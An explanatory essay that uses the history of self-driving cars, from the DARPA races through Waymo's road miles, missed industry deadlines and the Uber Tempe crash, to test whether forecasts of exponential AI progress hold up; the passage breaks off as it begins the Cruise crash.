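# Is AI progress exponential or slowing? What the record of self-driving cars says about other AI forecasts

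## What exponential progress means and how driving skill is measured

Self-driving cars, in which software does some or all of the driving, are among the oldest large projects in artificial intelligence (AI). In the 2000s, prototypes drove long courses by themselves. In the 2010s, companies announced dates for cars without drivers and missed most of those dates. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, but only in certain cities.

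In the wider debate about AI, one side holds that AI abilities grow exponentially and will soon reach levels that look implausible today. The other side expects growth to level off, and cites self-driving cars as a technology that seemed nearly finished and then took many more years. Both sides can be vague about what they are measuring. Driving skill, the number of self-driving cars in service and past predictions are separate things, and one can advance quickly while another doesn't change.

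### Exponentials, power laws and S-curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by a constant factor in each equal period, which gives it a fixed doubling time. If a car averages 100 miles between failures and that figure doubles every year, it will average 200 miles after one year, 400 after two, and 102,400 after ten. The tenth year adds slightly more than the previous nine combined. Exponential growth can also be slow, although people use the word in everyday speech to mean fast. A quantity that doubles every fifty years is growing exponentially.

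A power law relates an output to an input instead of to time. In AI the input is usually computing, and each tenfold increase in computing typically cuts the error by the same fraction. If a system starts with a 10% error and each tenfold increase removes a fifth of what remains, the error falls to 8%, then 6.4%, then 5.1%. Halving the original error takes roughly 1,300 times as much computing. But the amount of computing used in AI has itself grown exponentially. If it rises tenfold every two years, the error in this example falls by a fifth every two years, which is an exponential decline. If computing stops growing, the error stops falling, even though the power law still holds.

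Driving software follows such laws, at least over the ranges researchers have tested. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models at the driverless-taxi company Waymo on about 447,000 hours of human driving. The models' performance at predicting traffic and planning a path improved as a power law in the amount of computing, and their driving in simulation improved along with it. A smaller simulation study, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), found that the errors of a model trained to imitate recorded driving departed from a power law, nearing a plateau after about 20,000 traffic scenes.

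An S-curve looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The commonest version is the logistic curve, in which a quantity y grows at the rate

k × y × (1 − y/L)

where k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. The last term works as a brake. It is close to 1 while y is small and falls to zero as y approaches L. The table compares a pure exponential with two logistic curves that start from the same value at the same growth rate.

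| Period | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 943 |

### Why early data cannot settle the question

At period 4 the three columns differ by less than 2%, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. Four periods later the lowest curve has visibly fallen behind, but a forecaster still could not confidently tell the other two apart. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why. While y is small, the brake has little effect, so early observations reveal the growth rate k but almost nothing about the ceiling L. If the brake engages only once the quantity has reached half its ceiling, even an unlimited number of perfect measurements before that point would not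 reveal the ceiling.

Forecasts of when growth will level off have a poor record. Forecasters have announced an imminent peak in world oil production for decades, and production kept rising. A July 2020 paper cited by Sandberg and colleagues predicted a worldwide total of 14.12 million Covid-19 infections, but within about a year the count was at least ten times that. Fitted S-curves tend to place the turning point too early, close to the date of the forecast, whenever it is made. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, describes the same bias in fitting software, which flattens the curve as early and as low as its settings allow.

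None of this rescues the exponential, which is no better informed about the ceiling. It simply assumes there isn't one within range.

Researchers are having the same dispute about language models. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures an AI's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR fits an exponential to the results. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the same series and got a turning point of 6 June 2025. The known bias would also put the turning point there, about five months before the newest model in their data. Ge and colleagues say the data alone cannot rule out either shape. METR replies that it has seen no slowing, and that small changes in early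 data produce very different ceilings for the S-curve.

A separate reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to the data about equally well. AI reaches month-long tasks around September 2028 if the doubling time is constant, and around November 2027 if growth accelerates. Under the curve with a ceiling, it almost never reaches them. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the series up to May 2026 and still found exponential growth, which makes a turning point in mid-2025 hard to defend, though a later one remains possible.

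Ge and colleagues also make a better argument that does not depend on that fit. They prove that if overall ability is the product of several component technologies, each following its own S-curve and each taking off after the last, the total grows roughly exponentially until the final component's growth starts to slow. On this view, exponential growth continues only if somebody finds the next component, and we can't predict that from a curve fitted to past data.

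### The verdict depends on the scale

Even with perfect data, two people can look at the same car and disagree about whether it is still improving. Engineers often count reliability in nines, where each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. Suppose a car gains one nine a year:

| Year | Miles driven without failure | Nines | Miles between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 99% | 2 | 100 |
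| 3 | 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 4 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 5 | 100,000 |

Progress looks nearly finished by year 3 when plotted as a percentage, but it is a straight line when plotted in nines and exponential when plotted in miles between failures, with a doubling time of under four months. Andrej Karpathy, who spent about five years at Tesla, called the work a march of nines in an October 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In his account, each nine takes about the same amount of labour, and a demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first.

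The percentage scale is a reasonable measure of failures avoided. Going from 90% to 99% prevents 900 failures in every 10,000 miles, while going from 99.9% to 99.99% prevents nine. But a passenger who wants to sleep in the back seat cares about how far the car goes before it fails. Each added nine multiplies that distance by ten, so the late nines matter as much as the early ones.

Long computer tasks have the same arithmetic. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task made of many steps, where the AI gets each step right with probability p and any error ruins the whole. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is then

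H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An AI that is 99% accurate on each step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps in a row without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps, but its score on a test of single steps would rise by only 0.9 percentage points.

Equal steps on a logarithmic scale are not necessarily equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's software tasks are for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The same could be true of miles between failures. Going from 100 to 1,000 miles may require fixing a few common faults, while going from 100,000 to a million may require finding thousands of rare situations, which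 engineers call the long tail.

### Supervised driving and driverless service

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the usual levels of automated driving and is a standard from an engineering society. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, while the driver watches the road and steps in when needed. A Level 3 system drives by itself in set conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 system needs no such person within its set conditions, which may be a particular city, certain roads or fair weather. A Level 5 system has no such limits and works wherever a human could drive. The levels describe how the designers divided the driving between human and machine, not how well the car drives, so a Level 2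 car that goes a thousand miles without a correction is still Level 2.

The most important distinction for judging progress is between supervised driving, where a person in the car must watch and is responsible, and driverless service, where there is no human driver in the car. A failure every few hundred miles may be tolerable in supervised driving because someone is there to catch it, but a driverless car has no driver to do so. People can still help a driverless car from a distance. The SAE International standard (2021) distinguishes remote driving, in which a distant person steers or brakes, from remote assistance, in which that person only advises. In its example, a car stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car, which is still doing the driving, to go on.

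### Disengagements, crashes and rides

A disengagement happens when a test car's automation switches off or a human takes over. The main advantage of disengagements as a measure is that they are frequent enough to count early in a project. But they record decisions to intervene, which are only loosely related to danger, because a nervous driver takes over when nothing was about to happen and an inattentive one misses a real mistake.

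The figure also depends heavily on where people drive. If software goes 5,000 miles between disengagements on highways and 100 miles in cities, it averages 196 miles when the driving is split evenly. The same software averages 847 miles when nine-tenths of the driving is on highways. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* therefore gives city and highway miles equal weight in its estimate for Full Self-Driving, Tesla's supervised system. Its data come from a website that combines owner surveys with tracking apps, and METR warns that owners may use the system only where they already trust it. The bias could also run the other way over time, if owners try better software on harder roads. Comparing companies is even harder. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR finds it unclear what the claim means. The measure also loses its original meaning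 once the driver leaves the car.

Crash rates are closer to what the public cares about. But crashes are rare, so a small fleet's rate is mostly noise. The rate also depends on which crashes are counted: any contact, police-reported crashes, crashes with injuries, or crashes the car caused. A fair comparison with human drivers must use the same kinds of roads. When a human supervises the software, the crash rate cannot be attributed to either alone.

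Ride counts measure deployment. They show that people want the service and that a company has the cars, permits and money to supply it. A company can double its rides by buying more cars while its software stays the same, and much better software can go unused while the company waits for a licence. A large driverless fleet is some indirect evidence of skill, since frequent serious failures would probably shut it down, but we can't calculate the miles between failures from the number of rides.

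### The constant-failure-rate model

Converting miles between failures into a time horizon makes driving comparable with other AI skills. The simplest conversion assumes that a failure is equally likely at every moment of driving.

Let M be the mean time between failures. Divide a trip of length t into n short slices. The chance of failure in each slice is about t/(nM), so the chance of getting through all of them is

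(1 − t/(nM))^n

As the slices get shorter this approaches exp(−t/M), which is the chance of no failure by time t. The 50% time horizon is the trip length at which that chance equals one half. Solving exp(−t/M) = 0.5 gives

t = M × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 × M

Suppose a car fails once every 500 miles on average. At 30 mph, the speed METR assumes for city driving, its mean time between failures, M, is 500/30, or 16.7 hours, and its horizon is 11.6 hours. The car has an even chance of driving that long without a mistake, which would make an impressive demonstration.

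Suppose a self-driving system fails once every 500 miles, and its makers will not remove the driver until it fails only once every 500,000 miles. That is a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings. METR estimated a doubling time of about 20 months for Tesla's system and about 4 months for AI on software tasks since 2024. Ten doublings would take nearly 17 years at Tesla's pace and just over 3 years at the software pace.

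In the slow case, the car averages 4,000 miles between failures after five years and 32,000 after ten. By then it is 64 times as reliable as at the start, but only about 6% of the way to its target. After fifteen years it is halfway, and one more doubling will get it there. Someone who checks each year until then will find that the car still needs a driver, and may reasonably conclude that the technology has stalled, although the doubling time never changed.

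Raising the required reliability has a similar effect. At a success rate p, the horizon is −M × ln(p), so the car with an 11.6-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of 10 minutes, or 5 miles, at 99%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that under this model each extra nine of reliability beyond 99% divides the horizon by ten. Making up that factor takes 3.3 doublings, or about five and a half years if the horizon doubles every 20 months and 13 months if it doubles every 4 months.

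The formula also shows why safety takes a long time to prove. A fleet that has driven three times its true average distance between failures has a 5% chance of having had none. To show with 95% confidence that its cars fail less than once per 500,000 miles, a company would need about 1.5 million miles without a failure.

The failure rate may not be constant. Ord proposed a constant rate for AI agents doing METR's tasks, then abandoned it in February 2026. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that the risk of failure per minute falls as the agent gets further into a task, so the constant-rate model overestimates success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. Sinha and colleagues found the opposite in a simple test of repeated addition, where models made more errors once their context contained their own earlier errors, though models that reason before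 answering did not.

A car's failure rate is likely to vary because roads differ, and a car that has gone 300 miles without trouble is probably on an easy one. The 11.6-hour figure is therefore rough. The doubling time is more dependable, because if failures become rarer but the pattern of risk within a trip stays the same, horizons at every level of reliability grow by the same factor.

### The hype cycle

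Many people explain the years of waiting for self-driving cars with the hype cycle, a curve of expectations over time that the research firm Gartner has promoted since the 1990s. A new technology sets off a burst of excitement, expectations peak, disappointment follows, and steady adoption comes later. The objection is that the curve describes expectations after the fact and does not predict them. It has no dates or units, and it cannot be used to predict whether a disappointing technology will recover or disappear. It also does not measure performance, so the car in the worked example could have passed through the whole cycle while its reliability doubled every 20 months.

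## 2004 to 2018: fast early gains and the dates companies promised

One of the best-known early forecasts about computers and driving was too pessimistic. The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn against oncoming traffic as an example of work that would stay with people in *The New Division of Labor*, their 2004 book about which work computers would take over. Levy and Murnane (2005) explained why in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, arguing that a computer can replace a person at a task only if programmers can put the relevant information into a form the computer can use and express the processing as rules.

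The rules might come from the logic of the task, as when a kiosk issues a boarding pass, or from a statistical model fitted to past cases, as when a lender's software predicts which mortgages will default. Levy and Murnane thought a truck driver's left turn fit neither description. The driver combines what he sees in the street, hears from the sidewalk and feels through the brake pedal, and he can't explain how he does it. They put the turn in their hardest category of work, along with writing a legal brief.

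Six years later Google announced that it had Toyota Priuses driving themselves on public roads. Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) compared the two events to show how fast the technology was moving. The comparison is a little unfair, because Levy and Murnane had written only that it was hard to imagine discovering the rules, and Google's cars still had a trained person at the wheel. But Levy and Murnane were wrong to assume that a computer would have to do what the driver does, starting from the same sights and sounds. Engineers instead gave the car lasers and a detailed map, which made much of the driver's perception unnecessary.

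### The DARPA races

Much of that engineering began with DARPA, the US military's research agency. Congress had called for a third of the military's ground vehicles to operate without crews by 2015. In 2002 the National Research Council concluded that the military would miss this goal (Urmson 2015, *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*). DARPA responded with a series of races for driverless vehicles, offering $1 million to the winner of the first and $2 million to the winner of each later race.

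| Race | Course | Starters | Finishers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004, desert | 142 miles | 15 | 0 | 7.5 miles |
| October 2005, desert | 132 miles | 23 | 5 | 6 hours 53 minutes |
| 2007, mock city | 53 miles | 11 | 6 | 4 hours 10 minutes |

In the 2004 race, according to DARPA (2014), the best vehicle covered about 5% of the course. Many people concluded that the technology was nowhere near ready. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a similar course, and Stanford University's entry, Stanley, won. Using the best distance as a measure of skill gives a doubling time of under five months, about as fast as the pace METR has measured for AI on software tasks since 2024. This is a bad estimate because it rests on two data points and the course ended at 132 miles, so we don't know how much farther Stanley could have gone.

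The 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, took place on a former air force base. The robots had to obey California's traffic rules among about 50 cars with human drivers. Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe from a team led by Carnegie Mellon University, won. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, a paper by its builders (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008), reports that six robots finished, but only three without human intervention. Two robots collided once, at very low speed and without damage.

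### How the cars worked

Five laser scanners on Stanley's roof measured the distance to the ground ahead, and software turned the readings into a map that marked each patch as drivable, occupied or unexplored. The lasers reached only about 25 metres, too short a distance to stop at high speed, so the Stanford team used them to train a camera. Ten times a second, the software noted the colour and texture of ground the lasers had just shown to be clear, then looked for similar ground farther away. Sebastian Thrun, who led the team, writes in *Toward Robotic Cars* that this was essential to driving safely at almost 40 mph. The software then generated possible paths and picked the one that scored best on avoiding collisions and staying near the middle of the road.

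Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file that described the course as 2,935 points, with a corridor width and a speed limit for each stretch, so Stanley did not have to choose a route (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006, *Stanley*). When a faster robot caught up with a slower one, officials paused the slower one and the other drove around it as a stationary obstacle, so Stanley did not have to overtake moving vehicles either.

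Boss had to choose its own route and deal with traffic, so its software had three layers. The top layer compared possible routes and picked one. The middle layer applied hand-written rules about when to change lanes and who goes first at an intersection. The bottom layer planned the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. DARPA again supplied a map of the roads. A new spinning sensor with 64 lasers took more than a million distance measurements a second.

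Hand-written rules don't cover situations that programmers did not think of. Boss's software counted an object as a vehicle if it had recently moved and was in a lane or a parking lot. Boss would therefore wait behind a barrel as long as it would behind a stopped car. In one qualifying run, it backed off a kerb and raised a cloud of dust, which the software recorded as a solid obstacle. Boss turned its wheels back and forth for about a minute before moving on. In the final, a bug kept a car in the list of obstacles after it had driven away. After a long delay, Boss made a U-turn and drove an extra 1.7 miles to avoid the recorded obstacle.

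Boss still won, because it could usually get out of trouble on its own and a delay of a minute or two mattered little. Urmson and colleagues estimated that if Boss had been able to signal a person for help, it might have done so three times in the final, or about once every 18 miles.

### Why a good demonstration was possible so early

The races removed much of what makes driving hard. The 2007 course lacked the pedestrians, traffic lights, varied weather and dense traffic of a real city. Thrun added that none of the races tested how a car copes with new roads, moved lanes or construction zones. He called the cars "far too unreliable for practical use" and thought their components had to become orders of magnitude more reliable. The builders of Boss worried that a team can easily develop a car that passes a fixed set of tests but can't cope with a varied world. They knew of no formal method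 for proving that a car was safe in traffic.

A demonstration also needs far less reliability than a service. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and its engineers included Thrun and Chris Urmson, the Boss paper's first author. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, set the team ten 100-mile routes in California to drive without human intervention. The team completed the first by December 2009 and the last in mid-2010, according to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020).

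The constant-failure-rate model gives a rough idea of how reliable a car has to be to pass such a test if the team can retry each route as often as it likes. Suppose the car fails once every 50 miles on average. Its chance of completing a 100-mile route is exp(−100/50), or 13.5%, so it needs seven or eight attempts on average. Most failed attempts end early, so each route takes about 320 miles of driving and all ten take about 3,200. Google's cars drove more than forty times that distance in the project's first two years. A company that wants 500,000 miles between failures before it removes the driver needs a car 10,000 times as reliable as this one.

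Google's cars were probably much better than that by the end of 2010. Brad Templeton, a writer on robot cars, reported in *Google robocar breakthrough* that they had driven stretches of up to 1,000 miles on ordinary roads without the person at the wheel feeling the need to intervene. He said this had come sooner than he and many others had predicted. But 1,000 miles was the longest stretch, so the average distance between interventions must have been shorter.

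### Google's road tests

When Google revealed the project in October 2010, its cars had driven 140,000 miles. The Next Web's *Google has self-driving cars… Self-driving cars!* (2010) reported that they used cameras, radar, a laser scanner and maps that people had gathered by driving the same roads beforehand. The maps showed where the lanes were, so the sensors mostly had to detect what had changed or was moving. The team concentrated on freeways for the next couple of years because, according to the Rockefeller Foundation, Urmson considered them simpler than city streets.

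By August 2012 the total had passed 300,000 miles. Urmson (2012), in *The self-driving car logs more miles on new wheels*, wrote that the cars had had no accidents under computer control but still had to master snow-covered roads and temporary construction signals. The total reached 700,000 miles in 2014 and 2 million in October 2016, by which time 90% of the miles were on city streets.

Korosec (2016) interviewed Dmitri Dolgov, then head of the technology, for *Google's Self-Driving Cars Have More Driving Experience Than Any Human*. Dolgov said the team had solved the first 90% of the problem within two years and had spent most of its time since on the last 10%. That remainder included cyclists' hand signals, emergency vehicles, and construction zones, which Thrun and Urmson had both named years earlier. It also included a long tail of rare events, and the cars had already met ducks, a horse,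 and a woman in a wheelchair chasing a turkey. Dolgov's 90% was a rough judgement, not a measured success rate, but it fits Karpathy's march of nines.

The project left Google in December 2016 to become a separate company, Waymo, which then expanded its testing quickly. In November 2017, Waymo (2017) reported 4 million miles and its first cars on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. In July 2018, its cars were driving 25,000 miles a day, according to Segarra (2018) in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Have Traveled 8 Million Miles on Public Roads*. Three months later the company passed 10 million miles, according to Waymo's *Where the next 10 million miles will take us* (2018).

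| Date | Total miles on public roads |
|---|---|
| October 2010 | 140,000 |
| August 2012 | 300,000 |
| 2014 | 700,000 |
| October 2016 | 2 million |
| November 2017 | 4 million |
| July 2018 | 8 million |
| October 2018 | 10 million |

The total doubled about every 16 months over these eight years, and the last doubling, from 4 to 8 million, took eight months. However, a running total can only rise, and it rises faster when a company buys more cars and hires more test drivers. Miles also differ in value. Tesla's owners had driven more than 130 million miles with Autopilot, its supervised system, by May 2016. That was at least 65 times Google's total, but Dolgov pointed out that there is much less to learn from freeway miles than from city miles.

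### The promises and what became of them

Thrun said in 2010 that deployment was more than eight years away, according to Robohub's *Google’ self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010). He was about right, since Waymo began running a small driverless taxi service in an Arizona suburb in 2019. But as the test miles accumulated, companies began announcing earlier dates and larger plans.

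The announcements often used "autonomous" or "self-driving" for two different products. Most carmakers were working on supervised driving. Urmson called this the smaller technical step in 2015, but warned that drivers would stop paying attention. Google wanted a car whose rider only had to say where to go. Supervised driving and driverless service need such different levels of reliability that a date for one can't be used to predict the other.

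The table lists eleven promises. Gizmodo collected those by Lyft, Baidu and Honda in a 2021 article on missed forecasts. The promise by Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz cars, comes from Brooks (2020), in which the roboticist Rodney Brooks reviews his own, much more cautious predictions from 2018. Korosec reported Google's 2016 target, and the others come from company announcements and executives' public remarks.

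| Who and when | What they promised | By | Kind of driving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Sergey Brin), September 2012 | Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Unclear | Selected Phoenix-area residents began riding in April 2017, with a Waymo test driver at the wheel |
| Nissan, August 2013 | Several commercially viable autonomous models | 2020 | Unclear | Nissan sold only supervised driving |
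| Daimler (chairman), 2014 | Fully autonomous cars could be ready | 2025 | Driverless | Missed; a new chief executive took a "reality check" in 2019 |
| Baidu (Wang Jin), 2015 | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers | 2020 | Driverless | Missed |
| Ford, August 2016 | Cars with no steering wheel or pedals, in high volume, for ride services | 2021 | Driverless | Missed; Ford gave up on Argo AI, its self-driving developer, in 2022 |
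| Lyft (John Zimmer), September 2016 | Most Lyft rides take place in fully autonomous cars | 2021 | Driverless | Missed |
| Google, October 2016 | The technology is on the market (a hope) | 2020 | Driverless | Met on a small scale, in suburbs of Phoenix |
| Tesla (Elon Musk), October 2016 | A car drives from Los Angeles to New York with nobody touching the controls | End of 2017 | Demonstration with a person aboard | Missed |
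| Honda, 2017 | A Level 3 car on sale | 2020 | Level 3, with a driver ready to take over | On sale in March 2021 |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Driverless | Missed; its subsidiary Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022 |
| Waymo, 2018 | A driverless ride service for the public near Phoenix | End of 2018 | Driverless | A paid service opened in December 2018 with people at the wheel |

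Seven of the eleven clearly promised driverless cars or rides. Only Google's 2016 target was met on time, and it was also the least specific about scale. Ford promised high volume, General Motors promised dense cities, and Lyft promised a majority of its rides. Those targets depended on deployment as well as driving skill. Even if the technology had been perfect in 2019, Lyft would have needed tens of thousands of cars, along with depots and permits in every large state, within two years.

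Brin's and Nissan's promises are harder to score. Brin's was nearly right if a ride with a test driver at the wheel counts, and wrong otherwise. In 2020 Nissan's cars could steer themselves along a highway while the driver watched the road, but most people in 2013 would not have called that an autonomous car. Honda missed its date by only about three months, partly because it named a specific SAE level and chose one that keeps a driver in the seat.

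A collection like this makes forecasters look worse than they were, because its writers look for missed promises. Gizmodo also quotes a 2017 forecast by the consultancy McKinsey, which expected Level 4 cars within about five years, at first only in particular areas. McKinsey warned that validating the cars might take years because they had to encounter so many uncommon situations. This sober forecast described what followed well, but it attracted less attention than Lyft's.

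### California's disengagement reports

An outsider who wanted to check the promises against performance had little public data. The main source was California, which required each company testing on its roads to report its disengagements every year. These are the figures that Google, and later Waymo, gave to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles:

| Report | Miles in California | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
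|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 424,000 | 341 | 1,240 |
| 2016 | 636,000 | 124 | 5,130 |
| 2017 | 353,000 | 63 | 5,600 |
| 2018 | 1.27 million | 114 | 11,150 |

Waymo's distance between disengagements rose ninefold in three years, which is 3.2 doublings, or one every 11 months. But about two of those doublings came in the first year, and the distance barely changed in the second. From 2016 to 2018, it doubled every 21 months, close to METR's later estimate for Tesla's system. If we again assume that a driverless service requires 500,000 miles between failures, an analyst extrapolating from 2018 would expect Waymo to reach that distance in 2023 using all four reports, or in 2028 without the first.

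Neither calculation would have been much use, because Waymo put cars on Arizona roads with nobody in the driver's seat in 2017, when its California cars were averaging only 5,600 miles between disengagements. So either the company was taking a large risk or a disengagement was usually much milder than a crash.

Google's 2015 report supports the milder reading. It attributed 272 of the 341 disengagements to failures the car's software detected and 69 to drivers who took over for safety. Engineers simulated what would have happened in those 69 cases if the driver had not taken over, and in 13 of them the car would have touched another object. That is about one avoided contact every 33,000 miles, compared with one disengagement every 1,240 miles. The simulations could have been wrong, and Google both built them and reported the result.

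The state's definition also left room for judgement. Companies had to report a takeover if the technology had failed or if safety required the driver to step in, but they decided which takeovers qualified. Two companies could interpret the rule differently, and one company could change its interpretation, or its instructions to test drivers, between reports. Someone reading only the totals could not tell why they had changed.

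The companies also chose where to drive. Waymo's total for all states grew by about 6 million miles between November 2017 and October 2018, while Fortune (2020) puts its 2018 California mileage at 1.3 million. The California report therefore covered about a fifth of Waymo's driving. Moving its hardest tests into or out of the state would have changed the figure even if the software stayed the same.

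The series still shows a real improvement, since a ninefold change is difficult to produce by reclassifying alone. But it can't be used to calculate a precise doubling time, let alone to predict when a driverless service will start.

### The money, the minivans and the reasons for early dates

Investors and carmakers put money into self-driving cars before better measurements were available. In early 2017 Ford committed $1 billion over five years to Argo AI, a start-up a few months old, and the chipmaker Intel agreed to pay $15.3 billion for Mobileye, which makes camera systems for driver assistance. In March 2018 Waymo said it would buy up to 20,000 electric Jaguars.

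The largest order came two months later. On 31 May 2018 Fiat Chrysler said it would supply Waymo with up to 62,000 Pacifica minivans. It had delivered 600 by then. The two companies were also discussing a self-driving car for sale to the public. Fortune (2018) noted that Waymo gave no details of the terms and no date for completing the order. An agreement for "up to" 62,000 cars may commit the buyer to far fewer. Waymo never came close to that number, and still had only hundreds of cars in 2023, when it retired the minivans.

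On the same day as the minivan announcement, the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to put $2.25 billion into Cruise, and General Motors' share price rose about 13%. Carmakers' managers could easily see that being regarded as a leader in driverless cars was worth billions of dollars immediately, while the consequences of missing a date would come years later, perhaps after they had left. Wang Jin resigned from Baidu before 2020, and the Daimler chairman who made the 2014 forecast retired before his successor took the "reality check".

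Competition also pushed companies to promise earlier dates. A company that said 2030 while its rivals said 2021 would have struggled to hire engineers, who were scarce, or to raise money from investors who wanted a return within a few years. Tesla had another reason. From October 2016 it sold a package called Full Self-Driving Capability that the car could not yet deliver, so customers were paying based on its forecast.

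Incentives do not fully explain why people believed the early dates. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covered the industry but did not sell cars, thought in 2018 that the technology was close to large-scale commercial use. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, Lee (2025) recalls being excited by the minivan order. The evidence available to him could have persuaded a careful reader. The cars had gone from 7.5 miles of desert to 10 million miles of public road in under fifteen years, the latest California figure was about four and a half times the one for 2015, and Waymo had already taken the driver out of some of its cars.

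## 2018 to 2023: missed deadlines and the reasons for them

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car. The crash happened about ten weeks before the minivan order that excited Lee. Over the next five years, most of the promised dates passed, and several of the companies that had set them gave up.

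The delays had four main causes: rare situations, the difficulty of proving safety, the cost of running a service, and the loss of public permission after accidents. Only the rare situations directly limit how well a car drives. The other three can delay a car that already drives well.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US government agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the next four seconds the software switched her label several times between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Each change of label erased the record of her earlier positions, so the software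 could not work out that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would continue along their own lanes.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that she was in the car's path. It then held off braking for one second, a pause Uber had built in because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary stops. By then the car could no longer avoid her, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car was going 39 mph when it hit her.

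The car had enough room to stop. It was 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before the impact, and it needed about 140 feet even within the software's limits on braking. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its software was driving. That left only the operator to intervene, and she was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the crash.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Uber had put one person in each car, had not supervised its operators effectively, and had done too little to counter people's tendency to stop watching automation that usually works. Urmson had warned of the same tendency in 2015.

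Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalkers, according to the NTSB findings quoted in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, even though people cross roads away from crosswalks every day. The crash therefore suggests that a company could have a large budget and test cars on public roads while its software still mishandled a common situation. It gives little support to the idea that rare situations were holding the technology back.

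### Waymo opens in Phoenix while others close

In October 2020 Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in about 50 square miles of the Phoenix suburbs, an area with wide roads, little rain and no snow. Until then it had offered them only to some customers of its paid service. Waymo had first put cars on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat almost three years earlier.

The opening supported both sides of the argument about progress. The public could now order a ride in a Level 4 car, something many people had come to doubt would ever happen. But the service was tiny compared with the fleets companies had promised, and people in New York or Chicago would not have noticed any change.

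Starsky Robotics, a start-up founded in 2015 to automate trucks, had closed seven months earlier. Its trucks drove themselves on highways, and remote drivers steered them through exits and local streets. Crowe (2020) reported in *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown* that the company had raised about $21 million and that a further $20 million round fell through in November 2019. Its co-founder Stefan Seltz-Axmacher mainly blamed bad timing, since the AI breakthroughs investors were waiting for had not appeared and the trucking industry was in a recession.

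Argo AI, the developer that Ford had backed with $1 billion in 2017, closed in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and shifted its work to driver assistance. ABI Research's *Argo.ai Is a Canary in the Coal Mine for “Robotaxi or Bust”* grouped Argo with Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and Aurora as companies that had committed entirely to driverless vehicles. Uber and Lyft had already sold their own self-driving units. A carmaker in Ford's position could earn money from driver assistance right away, so it could stop funding driverless cars without believing they were impossible.

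### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

General Motors kept funding Cruise, which by August 2023 had permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. City officials were already angry that Cruise cars were blocking traffic and getting in the way of emergency crews. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using two investigations that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent.

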